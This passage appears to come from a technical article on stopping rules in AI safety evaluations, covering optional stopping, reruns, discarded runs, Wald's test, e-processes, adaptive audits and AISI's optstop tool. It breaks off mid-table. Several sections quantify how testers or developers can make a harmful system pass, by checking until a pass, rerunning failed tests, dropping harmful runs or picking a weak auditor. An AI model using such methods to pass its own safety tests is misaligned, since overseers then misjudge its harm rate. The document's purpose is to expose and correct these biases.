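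0.98²⁰ + 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ × 0.98⁸¹ = 0.668 + 0.053 = 0.721.

The same system therefore passes 72% of the time instead of 40%, with the same threshold and maximum number of trials. If the checks begin at trial 60, it passes 46% of the time. The table also shows the average observed rate when testing stops, and the results for a better system with a harm rate of 0.5%.

| First check after trial | Chance that the 2% system passes by trial 101 | Average rate reported for the 2% system | Chance that a 0.5% system passes |
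|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.06% | over 99% |
| 20 | 72% | 0.93% | 97% |
| 40 | 55% | 1.46% | 94% |
| 60 | 46% | 1.76% | 92% |
| 101 (single check) | 40% | 2.00% | 91% |

The first column is the minimum sample size, which determines how early a system can pass on a lucky start. With a minimum of one trial, a single harmless answer is enough. With a minimum of 20, the system needs 20 clean trials in a row, which happens 67% of the time. With a minimum of 60, it needs 60, which happens only 30% of the time. A minimum can't make up for a test that is too short, though. The 2% system passes even the single check far too often, because 101 trials can't reliably distinguish 2% from 1%. It would pass a single check after 1,001 trials about 1% of the time.

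Early checks also make a pass less informative. The 0.5% system passes 2.3 times as often as the 2% system in the single-check design, but only 1.3 times as often when checks start at trial 20.

A critic can use the same method to make a system fail. Suppose the testers fail a system as soon as its observed rate is above 1%, again checking after every trial from the 20th to the 101st. The 0.5% system, which is within the limit, then fails 39% of the time, compared with 9% if the testers check only once, at the end.

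### Repeated significance tests

Statisticians studied this problem in medical research long before anyone tested language models. A significance test computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a stated hypothesis were true. Researchers conventionally reject the hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%, so a single test rejects a true hypothesis at most about 5% of the time. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated what happens if researchers repeat the test after each new observation and stop at the first significant result. Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, gives some of their results:

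| Maximum number of observations, with a test after each | Chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, bell-curve data | Chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, yes-or-no data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The rates are lower for yes-or-no data because counts come in whole numbers. If the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, even five heads in a row give a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, so the first five tests can't reject that hypothesis. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) approximately reproduced the yes-or-no results with 10,000 simulations per setting and found a false rejection rate of 26% for up to 150 observations. These calculations all assume a true rate of 50%, so they show how errors accumulate but don't give the error rate for a test of a rare harm.

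Klim McPherson calculated that ten looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also calculated that each look would need a threshold of 1.07% to bring the overall rate back to 5%.

If researchers keep checking the results forever, an ordinary test will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one. The test measures how many standard deviations the total number of failures is from its expected value, and rejects beyond 1.96. When the test has grown to 100 times its earlier length, the old trials account for only 1% of the variance in that total, so the result is almost a fresh draw, with roughly another 5% chance of rejection. Testing forever allows an unlimited number of these draws. A stricter fixed threshold only delays the rejection, because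 the largest deviations grow without limit, roughly in proportion to √(2 ln ln n) after n trials. This growth is extremely slow, which is why checking the results 100 times produces an error rate of 37% rather than close to 100%.

The rule that passed the 2% system behaves differently because its threshold is a fixed distance from the true rate. As trials accumulate, the observed rate settles near 2% and becomes less likely to fall below 1%. If checks began at trial 20 and trials had no upper limit, the chance of a pass would level off at about 74%. Most of the distortion comes from the early checks, so a minimum sample size helps a great deal here, though it would not fix a significance test that someone could repeat forever.

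Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, attribute the distortion to checking results repeatedly and acting on them. A tester can watch a live dashboard without affecting the error rate, as long as nothing on it could change when the test ends. Sequential designs account for the repeated checks when calculating error rates. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, rejected judging evidence by error rates in favour of the likelihood principle, under which the stopping rule doesn't matter.

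### Testing until the system fails

Suppose testers run the 2% system until its first failure, at trial n, and report a harm rate of 1/n. The average report is

Σ (1/n) × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ = (0.02/0.98) × ln 50 = 0.080.

The average reported rate is 8.0%, four times the true rate of 2%. Very short tests cause most of the excess. The system fails on its first trial 2% of the time, giving a reported rate of 100% and contributing 2 of the 8 percentage points. It fails within ten trials 18% of the time, giving a reported rate of at least 10%. The median reported rate is 2.9%, much closer to the true rate, so most single reports would look plausible.

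Stopping at a failure can nevertheless be a good way to measure a rare event. Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, pointed out that a fixed sample size is awkward when nobody knows the rate beforehand. Counting 1,000 blood cells might give 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes need. But it might also give 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which is too vague for an estimate that small. In inverse sampling, the observer instead continues until a chosen number of rare events, m, has occurred. If this takes n trials, the obvious estimate m/n is too high on average, but Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that

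(m − 1)/(n − 1)

is unbiased. The last trial is always a failure, because that is what ends the test, so the correction removes it from both counts. The proof is short. The probability that the mth failure occurs at trial n is C(n − 1, m − 1) pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying by (m − 1)/(n − 1) turns this into p times the probability that the (m − 1)th failure occurs at trial n − 1. Those probabilities sum to 1 over all n, which leaves p.

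The correction needs at least two failures. At a true rate of 2%, stopping at the second failure after n trials and reporting 2/n gives an average estimate of 3.8%, while reporting 1/(n − 1) gives 2%. Stopping at the sixth failure gives an uncorrected average of about 2.4%. National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies the method to rare fish and gives the standard error for a rare event as at most about √m/(m − 1) of the estimate, where m is the number of events observed. That limit is about 49% of the estimate for six events, 24% for 20 and 10% for 100, however rare the event is.

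This precision can require many trials. At a harm rate of 2%, six failures take 300 trials on average, but at 0.01% they take 60,000, and a system that never fails would keep the test running forever. Most testers would therefore need a maximum number of trials, and Haldane's formula doesn't apply to a test that reaches the maximum before the sixth failure.

### Correct verdicts with biased estimates

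A stopping rule can distort an estimate without affecting the verdict. Suppose a protocol allows zero failures in 20 trials and the testers stop at the first failure. Stopping early saves money and doesn't change the verdict, because a single failure is enough to fail the system. A system that fails 2% of the time still passes the test 67% of the time. But if the testers report failures divided by trials run, the average reported rate for that system is 6.6%. Testers should therefore not use the result to estimate the harm rate, although the pass or fail verdict is still valid.

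Checking until the system passes distorts both the pass decision and the reported failure rate. When checks start at trial 20, a system with a true failure rate of 2% passes too often, and its reported rate averages 0.93%, mostly because 67% of tests stop at the first check with no failures. The individual trials are still unbiased. If many teams ran this protocol and someone pooled all their failures and trials, the combined rate would approach 2%, because the long tests, which contain the failures, would count for more than the short tests without failures. Pooling only works if the teams also share the tests that the system failed.

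*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods of Martingale Difference Type*, a 2025 paper on computer simulation, offers a different fix. It shows that an average can be biased if the results determine when to stop, so it uses the original data only to decide how many batches to run, then reports an average from regenerated data. A safety tester who stopped after 20 clean trials could run 20 new ones and report those, which would give 2% on average. This corrects the estimate, but if the pass from the original trials still stands, the system still passes 72% of the time.

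### Rerunning and extending a test

Rerunning a failed test gives a system another chance to be lucky. The 2% system fails a zero-failures-in-20 test 33.2% of the time, so if the testers allow three runs and accept any pass, the chance of passing is

1 − 0.332³ = 0.963.

The chance of getting at least one successful run is 67% with one run, 89% with two and 96% with three. A report that describes only the successful run would still be accurate about all 20 trials in that run.

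Longer tests are harder to game by rerunning them. With 200 trials per run instead of 20, allowing three runs raises the chance that a system with a 2% failure rate passes only from 1.8% to 5.2%. Raising that chance above 50% would take 40 runs, or up to 8,000 trials. But reruns weaken even a well-designed test. Three tries raise the chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes the 299-trial test from 5% to 14%. To keep that chance at 5% over three tries, each run would need 406 trials without a failure.

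That adjustment is the Šidák correction, which assumes independent tests. Ludbrook considers it too severe for successive looks at one growing data set, where each look shares most of its data with the last. The correction suits reruns with fresh trials much better, but reruns that use the same prompts are only partly independent. A system that always fails on one prompt will fail every rerun, so reruns mostly hide intermittent failures.

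Testers can also keep the original data and add trials only when the result is unwelcome. Suppose they start with the 299-trial test, extend it to 473 trials after one failure, and pass the system if there are no more failures. A system with a 1% failure rate then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If they also extend to 628 trials after a second failure, it passes 9.3% of the time. These extensions make the test easier to pass, even though adding data looks careful, because a system with a clean result never faces the additional trials.

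Ludbrook considers it a bad reason to extend an experiment when researchers never calculated a sample size and add a few more cases until the p-value reaches 5%. Researchers who planned a size from unreliable pilot data, reached it and narrowly missed significance may reasonably recalculate the size and continue. Ludbrook relays the argument that their final analysis then needs no correction, but it does, because they would have stopped if the first result had been significant. They have therefore taken two looks at the data, for which Ludbrook's table gives an adjusted threshold of 3% per look.

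Cost used to limit how often researchers reran experiments. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, observes that rerunning an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas another group of human participants must be recruited and paid. Failed attempts also leave little trace in the published work. Vaccaro is also concerned about retries inside the testing software, such as rules for handling refusals or unreadable answers. If the software silently resends refused prompts up to twice, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, the failure rate is inflated to 5.9%.

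### Discarding invalid runs

Some runs are invalid. If a server crashes before the model has done anything, it would be a mistake to count the run as either safe or harmful behaviour. But discarding runs distorts the results when harmful runs are more likely to be discarded than harmless ones, for instance because testers investigate only the results that surprise them.

If p is the harm rate and the testers discard and replace a share d of harmful runs but no harmless ones, the rate in the remaining data is

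p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

For a system with a true rate of 2% and d = 0.5, the expected measured rate is 1.01%. The chance of passing rises from 67% to 82% on the 20-trial test and from 1.8% to 13% on the 200-trial test. More trials would make the estimate more precise, but it would still centre on 1.01% instead of 2%.

Crashes can depend on what the model does, so dropping crashed runs can distort results even when nobody looks at the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Under strict memory and processor limits, 5.8% of tasks failed with infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits reduced this to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Dropping crashed runs would therefore exaggerate the agent's ability.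 If an agent succeeded in 60% of all runs and 5.8% crashed, dropping the crashes would raise its score to about 64%. In a dangerous-capability test, that would make the system look more dangerous than it is.

How testers treat timeouts matters even more. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of failed Terminal-Bench trials had run out of time. Extending the time limit closed a 20-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores with different supporting software. A tester who calls timeouts invalid and reruns them with more time has changed the test, so the new score no longer measures the same thing as the original.

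The opposite mistake is to store missing grades as failures. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case in which the grading code ran only when an agent's conversation ended in certain ways, and all other conversations counted as failures. Correcting this raised one agent's score from 0.30 to 0.43. On a dangerous task, the same error would make an agent look safer than it is.

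Several recent benchmarks have rules that limit which runs can be repeated or excluded. *Async-RBench* (2026) reruns an attempt only for a documented infrastructure fault, with the same task and settings, and never because of a low score or to select the best of several valid attempts. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) accounts for every run of its eight main agents, of which 768 were scored and 414 were not. Of the unscored runs, 215 failed because of the connection to the model's provider. Completion time and run status determined which runs counted, and running out of memory counted as the agent's failure.

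*InfraBench* (2026) retries a run only if the fault occurs before the agent starts work, so that an agent can't get another attempt by breaking its environment. If the agent does so much damage that the grading program can't run, it scores zero. This is sensible for a test of useful skills, where zero is a bad score. In a dangerous-capability test, however, a zero would count as a pass, so these runs would need a separate category.

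Testers can also check whether their exclusions matter by repeating the analysis with a different exclusion rule. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) found that 11% of its simulated user's decisions were wrong. It excluded a run for such an error only if the error could have changed a criterion that the agent failed. This rule could have inflated scores because it could remove bad results but not good ones. But when the analysis excluded every run with any simulated-user error, no agent's result moved by more than 2 points and no rankings changed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends saving failed calls, retries and the scores that caused each search to stop, which would allow similar checks for attacks on a model's safeguards.

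### Stopping for cost

Stopping early does not distort the results if the testers would have stopped at the same point whatever the results were. Running out of money meets this condition if the money would have run out at that point regardless of the results. The sample is then smaller than planned, but the ordinary formulas still apply to the number of trials completed.

Decisions to stop often depend on both budget and results. In *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) imagine a laboratory that might stop because money ran out or because the effect looked large enough, and that may have changed its stopping criterion in response to its funding and early results. Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals have guaranteed error rates only when the stopping time doesn't depend on the data, so those guarantees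 don't apply to this laboratory. Nor do they apply to an evaluation team that finds more budget after a bad result than after a good one.

Stopping once an estimate is precise enough can also distort results when harms are rare, because the precision depends on the results. Suppose testers stop when a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is less than 5 points wide. A run with no failures reaches that width after 72 trials, while a run with one failure needs about 110. The system with a 2% failure rate has a 23% chance of completing 72 trials without a failure, at which point the test ends with an observed rate of zero. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) identifies this danger in tests of rare capabilities. Pilditch's software for the UK AI Security Institute stops tests once estimates are precise enough, to save computing costs. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software by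 default multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the stopping rule.

A fixed deadline can also make quick outcomes look more common than they are if unfinished runs are discarded. *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2026) models computers that start a new run as soon as the last one finishes and discard whatever is unfinished at the deadline. In the paper's example, 25% of runs have a quick outcome and the rest take five times as long on average. With a very short deadline, the quick outcome makes up 62.5% of completed runs. If the quick outcome were an agent's refusal and the slow one a completed cyberattack, a true attack rate of 75% would appear as 37.5%.

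Longer deadlines reduce this bias, but adding computers doesn't. When each computer has completed ten runs on average, the quick outcome is still overrepresented by about 2 points, whether there are 100 computers or 5,000. Reia and Fontanari found that keeping only the first run from each computer makes the bias shrink much faster as the deadline lengthens, but leaves less data. Testers who can wait can remove the bias by fixing the number of runs in advance and letting every run finish.

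## Sequential methods that permit early stopping, and how they perform

Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids these distortions, but it wastes trials on systems whose result is clear early. Sequential methods let testers stop based on the results so far, using pass and fail thresholds that account for repeated checks.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control and published it in 1945. To use it, testers choose an acceptable harm rate, an unacceptable one, and the highest chance of error they can tolerate at each. After every trial they update a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate divided by their probability at the acceptable rate.

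Suppose the two rates are 2% and 0.5%, and the testers accept a 5% chance of error at each. The ratio starts at 1. A harmful answer is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, so it multiplies the ratio by 4. A harmless answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. The system fails when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19. Between those limits, the testers run another trial.

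| Harmful answers so far | Passes at trial | Fails if the latest harmful answer came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | cannot fail yet |
| 1 | 287 | cannot fail yet |
| 2 | 379 | cannot fail yet |
| 3 | 471 | 82 |
| 4 | 563 | 175 |

The thresholds limit wrong verdicts because testers fail a system only when its results are at least 19 times as likely at a true rate of 2% as at 0.5%. A 0.5% system therefore fails at most 1/19 as often as a 2% system, however many times the testers check the results. The same argument limits how often a 2% system can pass. In this example, the 2% system passes about 5% of the time and the 0.5% system fails about 3% of the time.

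A fixed test with 5% error rates would need 523 trials and allow up to five harmful answers. Wald's test takes about 250 trials on average for the system with a 2% harm rate and about 335 for the one with a 0.5% rate. According to *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), Wald showed that no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of these harm rates. A system in between, with a harm rate of 1%, takes roughly 500 trials on average, nearly as many as the fixed test. A single run can take far longer, so testers usually need to set a maximum number of trials and a third verdict for tests that reach it.

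*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to detect when an update has made an AI agent worse, and includes an "inconclusive" verdict. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 100 to detect a 10-point fall in success rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test used 78% fewer trials. For a fall from 90% to 80%, Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 trials whether the agent's true rate is 90% or 80%, which is just over half the fixed number. The test can stop sooner when the agent's success rate is well outside that range. For example, an agent that never failed would pass after 20 trials.

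### Looking at planned intervals

Wald's test checks the results after every trial, which is awkward when they arrive in batches or a committee has to review them. Group-sequential designs, which are common in medical trials, allow a planned number of looks at the data. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the result must be 2.41 standard deviations from the hypothesis, instead of the 1.96 an ordinary test requires. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 by the fifth look. It rarely stops early, but its final threshold is barely stricter than an ordinary test's.

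Arviv and colleagues use Pocock's thresholds to test models that interpret images. Their method assumes independent observations, a planned number of looks and an average that roughly follows a bell curve. The bell-curve assumption is reasonable for accuracy scores near 60%, but it fails for rare harms, as it does in tests with a fixed sample size. Testers can use exact binomial probabilities for those instead.

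Extending a 299-trial test to 473 trials after one failure lets a system with a 1% harm rate pass 7.6% of the time. A planned two-stage test can keep this below 5%. The system passes if it has no failures in the first 350 trials. If it has exactly one, the test continues to 514 trials in total, and the system passes if there are no more failures. A system with a 0.1% harm rate passes this test 91% of the time and needs about 380 trials on average. The same system passes a fixed 473-trial test that allows one failure 92% of the time, but needs about 460 trials on average even if the testers stop at a second failure.

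Using the records of 206 models, Arviv and colleagues found that estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took 80% fewer examples than running the full benchmark. They then compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. Their sequential method separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. This comparison favours the sequential method because it could continue to the end of a benchmark of about 14,400 examples when a pair was close.

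### E-processes and betting

An *e-process* lets testers stop at any time, for any reason, or continue past a planned stopping point, without the schedule that group-sequential designs need. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains the idea as a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. The gambler can't expect to profit if the hypothesis is true, so a large profit is evidence against it.

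Suppose the hypothesis is that a system's harm rate is at least 1%, and the testers want to reject it so that the system can pass. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each trial, putting 99.8% on a harmless answer and 0.2% on a harmful one. At odds that are fair for a 1% harm rate, a harmless answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.998/0.99 = 1.0081 and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. The average multiplier at a 1% harm rate is

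0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.

At any higher harm rate it is below 1. By *Ville's inequality* (1939), if the hypothesis is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% error rate, the system passes when wealth reaches 20. If a gambler who stops at 20 got there more than 5% of the time, their average wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible because nobody can turn 1 unit into more than 1 on average in a fair or losing game.

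With these bets, a system passes after 373 clean trials and needs about 200 more for each harmful answer. A gambler who put everything on harmless answers would reach 20 after 299 clean trials but would lose everything at the first harmful one. The zero-failure test is therefore also an e-process, with the largest possible bet. The more cautious bets need more clean trials, but they allow a system with a 0.1% harm rate to recover from a harmful answer. Such a system will eventually pass, after about 470 trials on average, whereas it fails the 299-trial test 26% of the time.

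Testers can change their bets as they learn, provided they place each bet before seeing the result. They can also turn the bets into an interval by running a separate game against every possible harm rate and keeping the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20. Statisticians call the resulting series of intervals a *confidence sequence*. With 95% probability, all of its intervals contain the true rate, so the guarantee holds whenever the testers stop.

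Tests that permit early stopping usually have less power than tests with a fixed sample size. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example in which an ordinary test with 100 observations detects an effect 91% of the time. A sequential likelihood-ratio test detects it within 100 observations 79% of the time if the size of the effect is specified in advance, and 47% of the time if the size has to be estimated from the data.

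Koning and van Meer show that testers can avoid this loss. They start with any valid fixed test and, after each trial, calculate the probability that it will end in rejection if the hypothesis is true. For the 299-trial test, this is the chance that a system with a 1% harm rate will get through the remaining trials without a failure. It is 5% at the start, 37% after 200 clean trials and 100% after all 299. If testing runs to the end, the verdict is the same as the fixed test's, so no power is lost. If the testers have to stop after 200 clean trials, they can use the 37% as the permitted error rate of a new test, perhaps with different prompts, and the overall error rate will still be at most 5%. The drawback is that this version seldom reaches a firm verdict early, and a pass in the zero-failure test still takes all 299 trials.

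### Audits that search for weaknesses

These methods all estimate or test one harm rate, but many auditors look for the worst behaviour they can find. They choose each case based on earlier results, so the failure rate they find is a poor guide to the average rate. Zhou and colleagues ask what such an audit can prove, and set up two opposed hypotheses.

The *model's null* is that the system meets a minimum score on every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of cases. Rejecting it means the audit has found a real weakness and the system fails. The *auditor's null* is that, within a budget of m trials, the auditor's method of choosing cases will settle on subgroups that score below the minimum. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

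A fail can come at any time. If the minimum accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets on a true accuracy of 65%, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.35/0.15 = 2.33, so four wrong answers in a row are enough to reach the fail threshold of 20. However, Zhou and colleagues prove that limiting the chance of a false pass to 5% also limits the chance of a deserved pass before trial m to 5%, so an early pass is unlikely.

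The proof compares two audits that choose from the same subgroups before trial m. The first then finds a weakness and stays on it, while the second never finds one. No test can tell the two apart before trial m, so any test must pass both equally often before then. Limiting false passes in the first audit therefore also limits deserved passes in the second. The auditor starts accumulating evidence for a pass only at trial m. Either verdict can then end the test, and the overall error rate stays at 5% without a correction for testing two hypotheses, because at most one of them can be true.

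#### The two experiments

One experiment used 448 questions from the science test GPQA but simulated whether a model answered each one correctly, which let the researchers plant weaknesses of known size. The required accuracy was 85%. Accuracy on chemistry was 25–40% in the version with the largest weakness and 60–77% in the version with the smallest, while a sound version scored 92–96%. Each audit had a budget of 40 trials and a maximum of 250, and the researchers ran 100 audits per setting.

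One study compared fixed sampling plans with an adaptive auditor, a set of small neural networks that learned to predict from a question's text whether the model was likely to get it wrong. The adaptive auditor detected weaknesses much more often than the fixed plans. It did best when it also estimated the failure rate as it went and spread its stake over different possible starting points, which reduced its losses while it was still learning. An auditor told where the weakness was could prove it in 15 to 25 trials. No method reported a weakness in the sound version of the model. Results were similar with budgets of 10 and 70.

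The other experiment used a real language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall but 58% of the time in its worst category, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. The best adaptive method again had the most power, except for an auditor given the weak categories in advance. The adaptive method learned to sample inaccurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was chosen.

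#### Why weak auditors pass flawed systems

In the GPQA experiment, the fixed sampling plans often passed systems with planted weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues consider these passes mathematically correct. An auditor who samples evenly from all subjects keeps returning to subjects where the model does well, so the test rightly rejects the claim that this auditor will settle on a weakness. The test controlled its error rate, but a reader could easily take the pass as evidence that the system has no weakness.

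The two hypotheses become exact opposites only if the budget is very large and the auditor is certain to find a weakness whenever one exists. Some algorithms have this property in theory, but that is little guide to what they find in 40 trials. A developer who wants a pass could therefore choose a weak auditor without breaking any statistical rule. As with Kaur's red-team campaigns, a regulator would need to see how the auditor performs on reference models. Good auditors also take longer to pass a sound system, because they keep finding its hardest cases.

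These experiments need few samples because their requirements are lenient. With an 85% minimum, a system can be wrong 15% of the time and still pass. If the requirement were a harm rate below 0.1%, an auditor could still prove a weakness with a few harmful answers, but a pass would take at least 2,995 clean trials after the budget, even with the boldest bet.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise

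Wald's test is used to choose between two claims, whereas optstop, Pilditch's software for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how well an AI model performs. The software fits a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates a success rate for each item but treats the items as related, so results on one item inform the estimates for the others. The Bayesian model produces a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the prior and the model are right.

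Testing stops when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In the main experiment, narrow enough means less than 5 percentage points wide at 97% probability by default. The software judges whether the interval has stopped shrinking by fitting a line to the most recent widths and checking that the slope is close to zero and isn't getting steeper. Either rule can stop repeats of a single item or end testing of a model on a whole task. The safeguard for success rates below 1%, which multiplies the interval's width by five, also makes the slope requirement five times stricter.

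#### Nine settings

Pilditch tested the tool on three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) at low, medium and high performance. Each of the nine settings had about 200 items with ten runs each, or 2,000 trials. The software ran every trial but recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened test with the full one on the same answers.

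The tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On pass-or-fail tests, the most common kind in safety work, it would have saved 59% to 84%. The shortened and full scores differed by 0.6 points on average on a 100-point scale, and by 2.2 points at most. In a stricter item-by-item comparison, the scores were equivalent in six settings, and the result was inconclusive in the other three. Across all nine settings combined, the estimated average effect of stopping early was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.3.

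These are good results for the benchmarks Pilditch used, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, but they are less informative about dangerous capabilities or harmful answers. The lowest success rate on a pass-or-fail test was about 5%, so the safeguard for rates below 1% was never triggered. The number of repeats saved also depends on the design, because a test that ran each item once or twice would have fewer to cut.

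#### The safeguard and rare successes

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately, in Appendix B.11, on simulated data. In the simulation with the rarest successes, the model succeeded in 0.65% of trials:

| Multiplier applied to the interval's width | Trials before stopping | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguard) | 120 | 2.7% |
| 5 (the default) | 910 | 0.8% |
| 10 or 50 | 1,590–1,920 | little more accurate |

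Without the safeguard, the tool stopped far too early and overestimated the success rate fourfold. On a capability test, that error would make a model look more dangerous than it is. A multiplier of five mostly fixed this. With higher multipliers, the tool used most of the budget and behaved erratically, sometimes stopping sooner than it did with lower ones.

But this experiment turned the safeguard on whenever estimated success was below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. The estimate without the safeguard was 2.7%, so if the software compares that estimate with the default threshold, the safeguard would stay off in the case it is meant for. Testers who expect rare successes would be wise to raise the threshold.

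They may also need a different model, because the software keeps every item's success rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability and so can't estimate a rate of 0.1% on a task. Even with the safeguard on, the default settings aim for an interval 1 percentage point wide, which is too wide to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

#### Intervals that cover too little

In another simulation, Pilditch checked how often the model's 94% intervals contained the true average success rate. They contained it about 80% of the time for true rates from 10% to 90%, 78% of the time at 5% and 95%, and never at exactly 0% or 100%. Early stopping did not cause the shortfall, because these tests had a fixed number of trials.

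Pilditch attributes the low coverage to small samples and to the model's indirect estimate of the population average. The second reason seems to explain nearly all of it. The software's interval is for the average over the tested items, but the simulation compared it with the average over the wider population they came from. In this simulation, variation between items contributed as much to the error as the remaining variation within them. An interval that omits the variation between items should therefore be too narrow by a factor of √2 and cover the population average 82% of the time. Its average width should be 7.1 points, close to the reported 7.0.

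If this explanation is right, the intervals are suitable only for claims about the items tested, and more repeats would make them less likely to contain the population average.

*Optimal stopping*, AISI's introduction to the tool, suggests that evaluators first try it on completed data, then run it in the background without stopping any tests, and only then let it end tests early. This would show whether shortened tests agree with full ones, but not whether the intervals contain the true rate.

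### Does the stopping rule matter?

Pilditch defends omitting an error-rate correction with the *stopping rule principle*, which holds that the reason for stopping is irrelevant to what the data show. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior (the updated distribution of belief) depends only on the prior and the probability of the observed data. If a system gives 20 harmless answers, the probability of that result at a 2% harm rate is 0.98²⁰, whether the testers had planned 20 trials or stopped because they liked the results. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 13.3% in both cases.

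Frequentists answer that the stopping rule changes how often a bad system passes. Checking the results from trial 20 onward raised the chance that a system with a 2% failure rate would pass a 1% threshold from 40% to 72%, and no calculation from a single result can remove that increase.

Both sides are right about the mathematics, but they guarantee different things. Suppose a regulator believes that 90% of the systems developers submit have a harm rate of 0.5% and the other 10% have a rate of 2%. It passes a system as soon as the posterior probability of the lower rate reaches 95%, and otherwise keeps testing. A system can pass after 50 trials without harm. All the better systems eventually pass, and so do about 47% of the worse ones. That error rate is very high, yet 95% of the systems that pass are the better ones, which matches the posterior probability the regulator required.

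This guarantee depends on the prior being accurate. If only half of the submitted systems are of the better kind, the proportion among those that pass falls to 68%. Wald's test partly protects the regulator against a wrong prior, because a system with the 2% rate has about a 5% chance of passing regardless of what other developers submit. But the proportion of passing systems that are good still depends on the mix submitted. If only one submitted system in ten has the lower rate, about a third of those that pass will have the higher one.

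An error-rate guarantee therefore suits a licensing rule that applies to everyone, especially if developers know the rule and may submit worse systems in response. A posterior is more useful for deciding what to do about one system, because the regulator can combine it with other evidence and weigh the consequences of a mistake. But the regulator has to justify the prior, and a developer shouldn't choose it.

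The two approaches sometimes agree. With even prior odds between the two harm rates, a Bayesian who requires 95% certainty uses the same thresholds as Wald's test, 19 and 1/19. More generally, if the hypothesis specifies a single harm rate, the Bayesian measure of evidence against it is also an e-process, so testers can report one number that has both interpretations.

Pilditch notes that in optstop the prior for individual items changes with the data, so the stopping rule principle strictly applies only to the model for the whole task. Under the principle, stopping doesn't alter the posterior, but this doesn't correct a model whose intervals have only 80% coverage even without early stopping.

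### Comparing guarantees and savings

Other recent methods are designed to give valid intervals from small samples. *CELEUS* (2026) builds a confidence sequence for a model's score on a fixed pool of items. It uses a cheaper model to predict the remaining scores, chooses to grade the items whose predictions are least certain, and corrects for this selection. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than other methods. The method reduces only the grading, because it first runs the model being tested on the entire pool, so it helps when experts have to grade the answers but does little when the model's own runs are the main expense.

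Extending the result from the pool to similar items requires an extra margin that depends only on the size of the pool. If half of a 5% error rate goes to this step, a pool of 1,000 items adds 4.7 points to each side of the interval. That margin may be acceptable for an accuracy score, but it is too wide to give a useful bound on the rate of a rare harm.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses older models' records to predict which questions will be most informative about a new model. Its confidence sequences stay valid even if the predictions are wrong, though they narrow more slowly when the predictions are bad. On some datasets, choosing questions at random did better than the paper's adaptive rules.

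| Method | What it guarantees | Reported saving or speed |
|---|---|---|
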